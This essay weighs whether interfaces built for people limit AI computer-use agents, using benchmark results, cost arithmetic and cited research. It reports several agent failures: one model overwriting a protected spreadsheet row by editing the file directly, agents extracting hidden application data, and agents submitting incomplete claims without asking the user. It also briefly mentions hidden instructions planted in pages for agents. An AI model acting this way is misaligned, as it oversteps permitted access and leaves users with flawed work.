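# Are environments built for humans the main bottleneck for AI agents?

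## What would it mean for the environment, rather than the agent, to be the bottleneck?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting on them. A chatbot can explain how to book a train, while an agent opens the booking site, picks the train and pays. An agent's environment is whatever it observes and acts on, such as a website, an office computer, a warehouse or a street. The interface is the part of the environment through which a user, human or machine, observes and acts.

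People designed nearly all of these environments for other people, with menus to read, buttons to press and stairs to climb. Some researchers and companies argue that this design now limits agents more than any weakness in their AI models. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, want websites to offer agents an interface of their own. Others expect the problem to shrink as models improve. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, think that a sufficiently capable agent will do as well through a screen designed for people as through programming commands. The two sides disagree about what mainly causes agents' limitations, and a single errand is enough to show what each would have to prove.

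### An expense claim in 493 steps

XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) follow an agent filing an expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, a test set of 108 long computer tasks. The user attended a conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and lodging reimbursed. The agent must follow a written guideline, fill in a report on an old reimbursement portal, find the receipts in a mailbox, check them against a bank account, attach evidence and submit the claim.

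An agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to the feature that lets its Claude models operate a desktop, describes this loop. The model receives the task and requests one of 17 actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at given pixel coordinates, typing or scrolling. A program on the developer's side carries out the action and returns the result. The model reads the result and requests the next action, until it replies without a request or reaches a limit. The software that runs this loop and supplies the model's tools and memory is called the harness. The model and harness together make up the agent.

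On the expense claim, the loop ran for 493 steps across five applications. At step 9, the agent reached the guideline page that lists account codes (10120 for conference airfare). At step 102, it opened a lodging receipt that shows a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. At step 139, it opened an earlier claim to find the user's employee number, which appears nowhere else. It submitted the claim at step 492 and earned 0.76 of the available marks. It lost some marks over the location for a daily allowance and a few missing images.

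Lù and colleagues formalize the loop. At step *t* the agent chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>* according to a policy that depends on the user's instruction, the current observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and the history of earlier actions and observations. The action moves the environment to a new state, which yields a new observation. The agent never receives the state itself. The interface therefore determines how much of the state the agent can observe and which actions it can take.

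### The routes into the same software

A computer-use agent operates software through its graphical interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus on a screen. It usually works from screenshots, which show what a person would see but omit anything hidden until a person uncovers it, such as the entries of a closed menu. The agent must also link an intention like "press Save" to the exact spot to click in the screenshot, a step called grounding.

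An agent can also read a web page as text. According to Mozilla's *Accessibility tree*, a browser converts a page's code into the DOM, a tree of objects for every element, attribute and piece of text. Lù and colleagues note that the DOM can exceed a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and providers bill for. At $2 per million tokens, reading a million-token DOM at each of 20 steps would cost $40 for one task.

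The browser derives a shorter description from the DOM, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar aids. In an example from the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, a button appears in the tree as a role (button), a name (Post Comment) and a state (focusable). An agent that reads this entry knows what the element is without working out where it sits on the screen. *Tactile* (2026) treats this separation of what an element is from where it sits as the tree's main value to agents. Desktop programs can publish similar trees, but coverage depends on the developer. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that content a program draws for itself may have no entry.

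Agents can also bypass the screen in two other ways. An API is a set of defined requests that one program can send to another to get data or trigger actions. A command line (CLI) takes typed text commands and returns text. Both are precise where they exist. Lù and colleagues observe that web APIs offer far fewer actions than the pages themselves and often lack simple ones, such as sorting a list of products. On the desktop, *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) finds that most applications have no general command line, and that the existing ones often handle little beyond import and export. An old expense portal may well offer neither an API nor a command line, so an agent would have to use the screen.

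### A definition and some invented numbers

Here, a bottleneck is the limit whose removal would improve the agent's performance most, with all else unchanged. The obstacle that appears most often in an agent's logs need not be the bottleneck, because removing it might help less than removing a rarer one.

Suppose an agent can complete an errand only if the site lets it in, it operates the interface correctly, and it decides correctly what to do. Suppose the chances of these, using invented numbers, are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.50. If the three are independent, the chance of success is their product.

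| Change | Let in | Operates correctly | Decides correctly | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Perfect interface | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Free access | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Perfect decisions | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Decisions are the bottleneck in this case. If an agent gets past a limit with probability *p*, removing that limit multiplies its success rate by 1/*p*, so when the success rate is a simple product of these probabilities, the bottleneck is always the smallest one. The ranking changes once that limit is removed. With perfect decisions, unrestricted access would raise success from 0.67 to 0.95, while a perfect interface would raise it only to 0.70. The ranking also leaves out how hard each limit is to remove. A company may be able to fix its web form in a week but have no way to perfect a model's judgement.

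The 0.95 for operating the interface covers the whole errand, so it also hides the effect of the number of steps. If each step went right 99.9 per cent of the time and no mistake could be undone, an errand of 493 steps would succeed about 61 per cent of the time, and one of 167 steps about 85 per cent. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the actual gap is smaller. Still, a design that needs three times as many steps gives the agent three times as many chances to go wrong, even if every button is easy to press.

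In a real run, someone has to separate errors in operating the software from errors in deciding what to do. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) divides each step of a screen agent's work into planning, perceiving the screen, inferring which actions are possible, and executing the chosen one. It counts a missed click as an execution error only when the model's written reasoning names the right target. By that rule, the wrong allowance location on the expense claim looks like an error in planning or perception, not execution.

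### The factors depend on one another

A better interface probably changes the agent's decisions too, though the multiplication assumed it doesn't. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context, and a clumsy interface fills it. Aggarwal and Welleck use a harness that deletes the ten oldest screenshots whenever twenty have piled up. Under such a rule, the expense agent would have lost the account codes it saw at step 9 long before it began the form at step 290, unless it had copied them out. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents (2026)* likewise argues that agents cope better with cues that stay visible than with earlier states they must reconstruct.

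Clutter can lower a model's accuracy even when the model still has all the information it needs. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone and amid irrelevant material. With the irrelevant material, the models produced up to 74 per cent less reasoning, and the largest cuts were in the checking that follows a first answer. When Shakespeare's plays were placed before each question, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, dropped from 74.5 to 67.8 per cent on 400 olympiad mathematics problems. The 74 per cent cut, however, came on a set of science questions where accuracy fell by less than a point. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses even when the padding was blank space and the model could recite every relevant fact. Neither study tested agents on screens, so applying these results to cluttered portals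 is an inference, though a plausible one.

In the invented example, suppose a cleaner interface freed enough of the agent's attention to raise the rate of correct decisions from 0.50 to 0.70. Success would then rise from 0.35 to 0.49, and the interface would become a better target for repair than access. Access can also depend on the route the agent uses. Lù and colleagues mention that services refuse programs that call an API too often in a short time.

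### Two tests

Researchers can't measure these chances directly, so they have to change something and observe the effect. One test keeps the agent the same and changes the interface. Wu and colleagues do this by giving one agent the same tasks, time limit and automatic checks on four releases of each of six desktop applications. They include only tasks that every release supports. Any difference in success should then come from what the developers changed between releases.

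The other test keeps the interface the same and changes the agent or replaces it with a person. Most benchmarks are tests of this kind, because they rank models on the same software.

Neither test works if more than one thing changes. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier comparisons of screen and command-line agents because the tasks, starting states, checks and permitted actions differed along with the interface. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same expense claim to an agent that acts only through terminal commands, and it finished in 167 model calls with a score of 0.88. This pair of runs cannot show whether the terminal caused the gain over 0.76, because the harness also changed and the model may have too.

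Harnesses also blur the line between agent and environment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat every result as the product of a model, a harness, an environment and the user who delegates the task. They warn that what is called "model performance" is often the performance of the whole arrangement. When a developer gives an agent a terminal on an unaltered computer, the interface changes but the software stays the same. A better score then shows that the agent had a poor interface to a serviceable environment. That supports redesigning environments less strongly than a gain from redesigned software would.

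A person is also an awkward substitute for an agent when testing an environment. If a clerk can complete a claim on a portal where an agent fails, the portal works for someone with the eyes and habits its designers had in mind, but the agent's failure could equally reflect a weak agent or a human-centred design. In one *OSWorld 2.0* hotel booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the Close button and clicks, but by then the button has moved. Holding the advertisement still would solve the problem, and so would an agent that watched the screen continuously. XLANG Lab attributes the failure to the architecture of screenshot agents and doubts that more reasoning could make up for it, yet its own records include a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement. Whether the environment or the agent is the bottleneck in cases like this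 depends on which of the two is held fixed.

### Success, speed, cost and range

Whether the environment is the bottleneck can also depend on whether we measure success or efficiency. When Aggarwal and Welleck gave one model the same operations through a graphical interface and through a text API, the scores stayed within four points of each other on four kinds of task. They expect success rates to converge, while efficiency may still differ. *OpenComputer* (2026) found that on 343 shared tasks, the two agents working through the screen passed more often than the command-line agent but took longer, averaging 288 and 622 seconds against its 141. The agents used different models or harnesses, so the differences are not purely due to the interface.

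Cost can vary independently of success rate, as the $40 page shows. Range, the set of tasks a route can handle, also has to be measured separately, because an average over tasks that both routes can handle omits every task that only one of them can. When success rates are equal, a firm that files ten thousand claims a month may choose a route by time and price, but someone with one claim on a portal without an API has to use a route that can handle that portal.

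### Obstacles by design and obstacles on purpose

Design barriers are obstacles that exist because someone designed a thing for human senses, hands or habits. Gao (2026), in *Affora*, distinguishes what an interface shows on screen from what it declares in its code. A rectangle may look like a button even though the code declares nothing that a program could press, and a list of choices may enter the code only after a click. In a controlled series of repairs, Gao raised an agent's success rate from 43 to 67 per cent by correcting such declarations, and to 90 per cent by also exposing the choices and current state.

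Other obstacles are access barriers, which are meant to keep automated visitors out or limit them. They include CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), bans in a site's terms of use, and robots.txt (a file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone). Lù and colleagues say sites use these barriers partly because automated traffic can slow a site for its human users. They add that such rules can restrict an agent that assists a disabled person as much as one that copies the whole site.

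The two kinds of barrier differ in purpose, though they may affect the agent identically. A useful test is whether the owner would call the obstacle a fault on learning that it had stopped a customer's agent. The drifting advertisement is a design barrier by this test, because its maker wanted to catch a shopper's eye and gains nothing when the shopper's agent cannot reach the checkout. Either better models or better pages can remove such a barrier. But an agent that learns to solve a CAPTCHA still lacks the owner's permission, and the owner can respond with a harder puzzle, which is also harder for people.

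Benchmarks often omit access barriers. *OSWorld 2.0* runs on its own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid the anti-bot blocks of live sites. In the invented example, this would set the first factor to 1.00, and anyone using the scores to predict success on the open web would have to change it back to 0.70.

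## Why might a world designed for people hold software agents back?

Lù and colleagues make the fullest case that environments designed for people hold agents back, though only for websites. They think researchers were wrong to build agents that use the web the way people do. One of their example tasks is to find all white shoes in size 10 and add them to a wishlist. The page suits a person, who scans, scrolls and clicks, but an agent can lose information, money or time at each step.

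### Too little in the picture, too much in the code

If an online shoe shop lists its sizes in a closed drop-down menu, a screenshot won't show them. The agent has to open the menu and then read another screenshot. The page's DOM may already contain the sizes, but they are mixed in with irrelevant styling details and server identifiers.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's view of the page affects its performance on 2,910 short tasks, each involving one web control such as a date picker. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1 per cent when it got the accessibility tree along with a screenshot and could pick elements by identifier, but 48.9 per cent when it got only the screenshot and had to supply coordinates. The newer and larger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the screenshot alone, passing 83.8 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent when it also had the accessibility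 tree.

The extra code can also be useful. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave models 330 office tasks, once with the accessibility tree and once with the page's full HTML, including its layout information. GPT-5.1's score rose from 55.8 to 73.3 per cent with the HTML, while that of the small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4 to 27.6. The stronger models gained mostly on filtering and sorting lists and reading charts. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that these models used the layout code to work out which elements covered others, and so avoided clicks that would have landed on the wrong element.

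That result partly supports Lù and colleagues' argument and partly weakens it. The short description that browsers make for screen readers leaves out things an agent can use, which is a reason to make a description for agents. But the better models can now handle the full page, and its length mainly makes them more expensive to run.

### The $40 errand, recalculated

Lù and colleagues based their $40 estimate on the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The arithmetic is right, but a million-token page is extreme. The million-token figure comes from *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a tool that shortens a page's raw code before the model reads it and mentions that the raw code can exceed that size.

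Typical figures are much lower. *Prune4Web* (2025) reports that the DOM of a modern page is usually 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In the office tasks, Enomoto and colleagues counted an average of 56,653 input tokens per step with HTML and 6,720 with the accessibility tree. One harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) passes on only visible, clickable elements and caps the input at 26,000 tokens.

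| What the agent reads at each step | Tokens per step | 20 steps at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| DOM of an extreme page | 1,000,000 | $40.00 |
| DOM of a typical page | 10,000 to 100,000 | $0.40 to $4.00 |
| HTML in the office tasks | 56,653 | $2.27 |
| Capped input | at most 26,000 | at most $1.04 |
| Accessibility tree in the office tasks | 6,720 | $0.27 |

Most of the rows leave out the agent's memory of earlier pages. If each page is *P* tokens long and a harness resends every earlier page at each step, it sends *P* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. For 20 steps, that is 210*P* instead of 20*P*, and the 27-cent errand would cost $2.82. Harness builders have found ways to avoid this too. Enomoto and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look back over nine steps but sent only what had changed between pages. Its input fell from 39,011 tokens per step to 13,670, and its score stayed at 58.8 per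 cent.

Other methods shrink the page before the model reads it. *Prune4Web* has a model write a small program that filters the whole DOM, leaving 25 to 50 times fewer elements to choose from. *FocusAgent* (2025) adds a security reason for pruning, since a shorter page gives an attacker less room to hide instructions meant for the agent. Lù and colleagues objected that earlier filters usually fail to generalize to new websites and tasks.

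Some systems avoid rereading the page. ActionEngine, for example, turns recurring sequences of clicks into programs. It cut the cost of a task from $0.71 to $0.06 and the number of model calls from 10.2 to 1.8, according to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

Agents that work from screenshots have also cost far less than $40 in recent tests. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed and priced agents on standard machines. On OSWorld, an older set of desktop tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the top score of 91.6 per cent for $0.11 per task. On the much longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, the same model averaged 59.9 per cent for $2.91, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 75.0 per cent for $7.39. These tasks differ from the shoe errand, so the results do not directly correct the $40 figure, but they suggest that long jobs on a screen designed for people still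 cost dollars, while short ones cost cents.

### Many small actions and brief signals

A shop could let a program add ten pairs of shoes to a wishlist with one request. On the shop's web page, the program has to filter, scroll and click to do the same thing. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), people needed 41.4 steps on average for complex office tasks, and two computer-use agents of the time needed 1.2 and 2.1 times as many. Each step is another chance to fail, so an agent that cannot undo mistakes must get each step right 99.74 per cent of the time to finish nine in ten 41-step tasks.

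Agents have particular trouble with sliders, drag-and-drop lists and splitters (bars that resize two neighbouring panels). A person can operate these in one or two steps, but the agents Guan and colleagues tested averaged below 60 per cent on them. This is probably because an agent that sees only still pictures has to judge how far to drag in advance, while a person can watch the slider move and adjust.

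Pages also signal success in ways that are easy to miss. In one *ComponentBench* task, a page shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent must filter the invoices for late payments in euros and then press that table's Apply button. Until it does, the chosen filters appear on the screen but have not taken effect. A text interface can report failure more explicitly. In BrowserGym, an agent that tries to click a search button covered by a pop-up menu gets an error message. An agent that clicks by coordinates would get another screenshot, and would have to notice that the search had not happened.

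Screens also update at a pace that suits people. A usual set-up takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra's average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The screenshots now arrived before the program had reacted. In one run, the agent opened a Save As window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and took 5.8 seconds to ask for another. A well-timed pause of about a tenth of a second would have given the window time to appear, but current models rarely use such pauses well.

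In the same experiment's ordinary set-up, the environment's processing took 12.68 of the 89.5 seconds, about a seventh, so slow screens could account for at most that much of the time. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) likewise traces most of the delay to model calls for planning, reflecting and judging.

The page is partly responsible for those model calls, because it determines how many clicks a job needs and the agent may stop to think after each one. But the agent partly controls how often it stops, since it can issue several actions at once. When Aggarwal and colleagues prevented GPT-6 Astra from doing this, its score stayed at 91.6 per cent, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

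### Why not just use an API?

An API would remove most of these problems, and many sites already have one. But Lù and colleagues object that existing APIs lack some actions, and that a developer who added them would have to rework much of the system solely for agents. Until someone does, an agent has to use the page for any action the API doesn't support.

Safety is also a concern. Many sites have internal APIs that their own pages use to communicate with their servers, and these are designed to be called from a browser. An agent with a key that grants broad access to such an API could bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that a page would require.

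Even the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which programs describe their functions to AI models, has limitations for agents. An agent that has fetched a list of shoes must request the whole list again to get it sorted by price, because the protocol does not keep track of the list already sent. Function names and inputs also vary between services. For example, to fetch a file, one code-hosting site may require an owner and a repository, while another requires a project number.

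Their alternative is an "agentic web interface" based on six principles. It should follow a common standard, so that an action works the same way on every site. It should keep people in charge, for instance by letting a user pause an agent and redirect it. It should be safe against hostile agents and hostile content, and give the agent only the information the task needs. It should also be cheap to host and easy for developers to build and maintain. A shop that followed these principles might send an agent small versions of its photographs instead of a 100-megabyte gallery, and make agents queue when many people are using the site.

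Lù and colleagues offer no prototype because they want many groups to share in the design, so they have no measurement of how much an agent would gain. Their conclusion calls human interfaces "a bottleneck for research on web agents", and they argue well for that narrower claim. A site can move to a new programming framework, changing all the code an agent reads, while looking the same to people. It can also change its looks and keep the code. Either change may break some research group's workaround. But a problem for researchers is not necessarily the limit whose removal would help agents most.

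### A cost, or the main limit?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran computer vision at Tesla, came to a similar demand through his own programming. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025, he describes building MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus. With AI writing the code, he had a demo within hours. Adding logins, payments and a web address took another week, nearly all of it spent clicking in a browser. The instructions for one login service listed which address to open and which drop-down to choose from, and he wondered why the computer wasn't doing this itself.

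Karpathy proposed writing for agents as well as people, with documentation in plain text, a file describing each site for language models, and commands in place of instructions to "click". Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, records his underlying idea that agents are a third kind of user, after people, who use screens, and programs, which use APIs. Karpathy granted that models could already click through websites, but he thought this was expensive and difficult enough that developers should make software easier for them to use. He expected many sites never to adapt. He also wanted to keep graphical interfaces for people, who can check an AI's work faster by looking than by reading.

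By 2026 Karpathy was still asking for infrastructure made for agents, according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of an interview with him. But he named himself as the bottleneck, because he still had to understand what was worth building and direct the agents to it. His app MenuGen had given him a reason to think so, when an agent working on it made a mistake that a better interface would not have prevented. The agent linked customers' payments to their logins by comparing email addresses, which failed when a customer used a different address for each.

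Other papers discuss the problem in broader terms but do not settle the question. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a future web architecture in which agents browse and negotiate with one another for their users, but they do not test what limits agents now. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) extends the idea to software in general, calling for interfaces with structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable execution in place of pages and fixed workflows.

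*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) calls the present web hostile to agents, though much of its evidence concerns blocking and money. The network company Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, when Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site. The essay *The Web We Want Vs. The Web We Have* starts with a complaint about two proposals buried in a 120-page PDF on a small town's website, but it too blames agents' troubles largely on defences against bots. Tidier pages would not remove these barriers to access.

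Cost can still decide whether anyone uses an agent. If an errand is worth $5 to someone, an agent that costs $40 is no use to them even if it always succeeds, but they might use one that costs 27 cents. Aggarwal and colleagues report that leading models score 78.7 to 86.1 per cent on a checked version of OSWorld, above the human reference of 72.4, but they call speed and cost a major bottleneck for adoption. The interface accounts for only part of the cost. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 91.6 per cent using the same screens, but Astra cost $0.71 per task and Flash cost $0.11.

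### Was the web made for programs all along?

Kin Lane, who writes about APIs, thinks this complaint gets the history wrong. In *The Web and APIs Weren't Built for Autonomous Agents*, Lane (2025) replies to Yang and colleagues that the web was made for bots and automation as well as for people. He points to the User-Agent header, which identifies a program to a server; media types, which label the format of a reply; and link relations, which specify what a link is for. For years he urged companies to adopt hypermedia APIs, whose replies list the actions a program can take next. He says most declined because it was cheaper to have human developers connect services by hand.

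His account fits the web of documents well. To read an article, a program needs only to request it and follow links, and search engines have worked this way for decades. Bandara and colleagues note that robots.txt, which was written for crawlers, dates from 1994. They propose that agents identify themselves in request headers, which extends a mechanism on Lane's list.

Lane's reply fits less well when pages behave like applications. The shop's size menu, a drag-and-drop list or a filter with an Apply button runs as code inside the browser. The web's basic protocol delivers that code, but its headers and media types don't describe how an agent should operate the controls. The developer has to describe that separately, and often hasn't. The reply fits worst for CAPTCHAs, which site owners use to block programs.

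On the remedy, Lane is closer to Lù and colleagues than his tone suggests. A hypermedia reply that listed the shoes could include a link for sorting them by price, the kind of action they find lacking in ordinary APIs. Lane gives an economic explanation for why most companies left out these existing techniques, which gives anyone hoping for a redesign reason to worry. Some sites are now adopting interface standards for agents, but an owner who previously found automation too expensive to support needs a new reason to pay for it. That reason is harder to find if agents can manage with the old page.

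## Can current agents operate software through the screen?

In April 2024, XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released *OSWorld*, a benchmark of how well agents use desktop software made for people. *OSWorld* gives an agent a working computer and 369 tasks in programs such as a browser, an office suite and an image editor. A script checks the result of each task. At release, people completed 72.36 per cent of the tasks and the best model 12.24 per cent. The models failed mainly at grounding, which means locating the right item on the screen, and at knowing how particular programs work.

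Those results made it reasonable to call the screen the bottleneck. Models have changed a great deal since then but still operate nearly the same programs, so later scores show how much of the gap better models could close without redesigning the software.

### From 12 to 92 per cent

The tasks changed somewhat over time. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months working through some 300 reported problems. Some sites had blocked agents, including shopping sites that turned them away as robots and the car hire site Budget.com, which had added a CAPTCHA. Other sites had changed. For example, speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task needed. Some scoring scripts also marked correct answers wrong. One task treated a certain change to the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, but agents managed it by installing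 an extension.

XLANG Lab sent some traffic through proxies, replaced heavily protected sites with similar ones and accepted more solutions as correct. Some early failures were therefore caused by the websites or the grading, and the 2024 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable. Comparing only scores on the repaired benchmark is cleaner.

| Agent | Reported | Success on the repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
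| GPT-4o | July 2025 | 5% |
| o3 | July 2025 | 23.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | July 2025 | 43.9% |
| CoACT-1, a system built from several models | July 2025 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 83.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June 2026 | 85.4% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come from the developers' own reports, which R&D World (2026) compared. Aggarwal and colleagues measured an even higher score, 91.6 per cent, for the best agents. These scores are well above the 72.36 per cent that people achieved, but those people worked on the unrepaired tasks, so the real margin is probably smaller.

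Part of the rise came from better grounding, which means finding the right place to click. OpenAI's o3 scored at most 23.0 per cent on its own in XLANG Lab's 2025 tests. It scored 53.1 per cent inside GTA1, a system that uses a separate model for grounding. GTA1 also changes other things, so grounding may not account for all 30 points. But o3 could evidently plan many tasks that it could not carry out on the screen. Today's general models can score above 80 per cent without a separate grounding model.

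### Workflows that take people an hour and a half

A typical task in the original benchmark takes a person about two minutes and rarely involves more than one or two programs, so an agent can do well without remembering much. XLANG Lab built *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, because it thought the high scores overstated what agents could do at work.

The 108 tasks in the new set include applying for a visa, editing video and rebuilding a machine part in the engineering design program FreeCAD. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single requests such as a click or a typed command) per task, compared with about 30 in the older set.

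A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90 per cent of the tasks, after learning each trade from tutorials, manuals and the software itself. Two other people then completed every task to confirm that it was possible, so when an agent fails a task, people have already done it with the same software. But the tasks are not a random sample of office work, so a score of 20 per cent does not mean that agents can do a fifth of it.

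Some tasks change while the agent is working. An email or chat message may arrive with a new rule, and the agent has to notice it and revise what it has already done. Other tasks leave out a fact that only the user knows. The agent can ask a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers only from facts written for that task. Often the agent must also work out details the instructions don't state, such as the employee number on an expense claim.

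The grading programs check the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An AI model judges what is hard to check by program, such as whether an email suits its context, but its judgments account for only 11.5 per cent of the marks. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of checks passed, with some checks worth more than others.

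Within a limit of 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6 per cent of tasks with a partial score of 54.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0 per cent, with a partial score of 49.5 per cent. Opus cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $25.

Opus earned an average of 43 per cent of the marks on tasks it didn't complete, so these numbers don't mean that agents usually get nearly everything right and miss one small thing. Every completed task earns full marks, so completed tasks contribute 20.6 of Opus's 54.8 points. The other 79.4 per cent of tasks contribute the remaining 34.2 points.

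Agents did worse on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. This is roughly what one would expect if a long series of small actions on a screen gave agents too many chances to slip, but GPT-5.5 also usually stopped on its own with work still undone. It did about equally well with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and used an average of only 95 steps when allowed 500.

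### A purchase order whose rules change

In one purchase-order task, for example, the agent has to read requests in a team chat and add the approved purchases to a workbook that has a protected row. While it is reading one request, a new message overrides an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors again. A careful clerk would recheck the earlier decisions after each message.

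Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 bypassed the spreadsheet program, edited the code inside the workbook file, and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the purchases as new entries. XLANG Lab says the agents treated the chat as irrelevant when it should have changed their understanding of the task. Trouble finding buttons on the screen didn't cause either failure.

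The same pattern appears in other tasks. Agents dropped constraints in the instructions, such as a required file format or naming rule. In the visa task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing proof of funds. On the expense claim, Opus 4.7 submitted the form without catching the wrong and missing details. XLANG Lab suspects agents forget such details because they keep them only in their running reasoning, which the harness or the model compresses as the task goes on.

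Agents also spent little effort correcting their mistakes. When the researchers sorted the agents' activity into categories, recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7 per cent for every model. Checking results made up another 9.8 per cent on average. Agents that noticed a problem often carried on with their original plan.

It is harder to say how often each weakness mattered. Opus 4.8 left about 86 of the 108 tasks unfinished. Only 10 tasks test whether agents keep up with changes that arrive during the work, and only 6 test whether they know when to ask the user. Together that is at most 16 tasks, so these two weaknesses can't explain most of the failures. Unstated facts and long lists of items to keep track of each appear in 43 tasks, so they could explain more.

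XLANG Lab labelled runs by three models to find out what had stopped the agents. The labels recorded whether an agent handled the difficult part of a task, reached it but failed, or never reached it. Agents were weakest where they had to recover unstated information, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or follow changes. An interface could help with some of this, for instance by showing all the approvals in one list, but a person using the same programs also has to remember and check the same things.

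### Was screen control really solved?

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the failures "are not about basic GUI control or coding". That conclusion rests mostly on reading records of what the agents did. The researchers did not improve an agent's control of the screen while keeping everything else the same, which would show directly how many points the agent lost to poor control. Several of their findings suggest that screen control still affected the results.

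The agents often avoided the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, APIs or direct changes to files. Opus 4.7 spent about 37 per cent on these methods and about the same on the graphical interface. In about a third of 216 runs by the two models, the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14 per cent it extracted hidden data from an application. A score on this benchmark therefore partly measures how well an agent completes tasks without using the screen.

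Working around the screen did not give GPT-5.5 much of an advantage. Its partial score was 49.5 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for Opus 4.7, which used the screen far more. The models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the interface itself. The purchase order does show one risk of bypassing the screen, because the protected row is easier to overwrite in the file's code than in the spreadsheet program.

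Agents also spent effort reading the screen even when they read it correctly. Linking what was on the screen to the task was their most common activity, at 15.5 per cent, followed by carrying out actions, at 10.1 per cent, and then working out what the available tools do. A cleaner interface might free some of that effort for checking, though the study did not test this.

Of the tasks a skilled person can finish in under half an hour, only 11.1 per cent were easy for agents, and 44.4 per cent were hard. XLANG Lab attributes much of this to tasks like closing the drifting advertisement on the hotel booking page or checking an edited video by eye. These failures fit the claim about human-centred design better than anything in the purchase order, but only 6 of the 108 tasks have a screen that keeps changing while the agent acts.

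Precise visual work is more common, appearing in 45 tasks. Of the two leading models, GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 per cent on these tasks, slightly above its overall average, while Opus 4.7 scored 43.9 per cent, about five points below its own. In the FreeCAD task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. XLANG Lab attributes this to weak knowledge of the field, because the agents failed to keep track of which dimension belonged to which feature, but poor spatial perception could cause much the same error.

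WeaveBench, another benchmark from June 2026, gives stronger evidence that the screen still matters. Every capable model did worst in the domains that depended most on the screen. If agents had mastered graphical interfaces, those domains would probably be no harder than the rest.

But screen-heavy tasks also tend to require different skills. Someone arranging a poster or cutting a film has to judge how the result looks, and an agent that always clicked in the right place would still need that judgement. To separate the difficulty of the work from the difficulty of using a screen, researchers would have to give agents the same visual work through another interface. Until then, WeaveBench is good evidence that agents are weak at work done on screens, but weaker evidence that the screen is the cause.

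I would expect the answer to differ between kinds of software.

The June models could already do nearly everything the screen required on an expense portal, where the controls are buttons and text boxes, but looking at the screen is a large part of the work in a video editor.

### What has changed since June 2026

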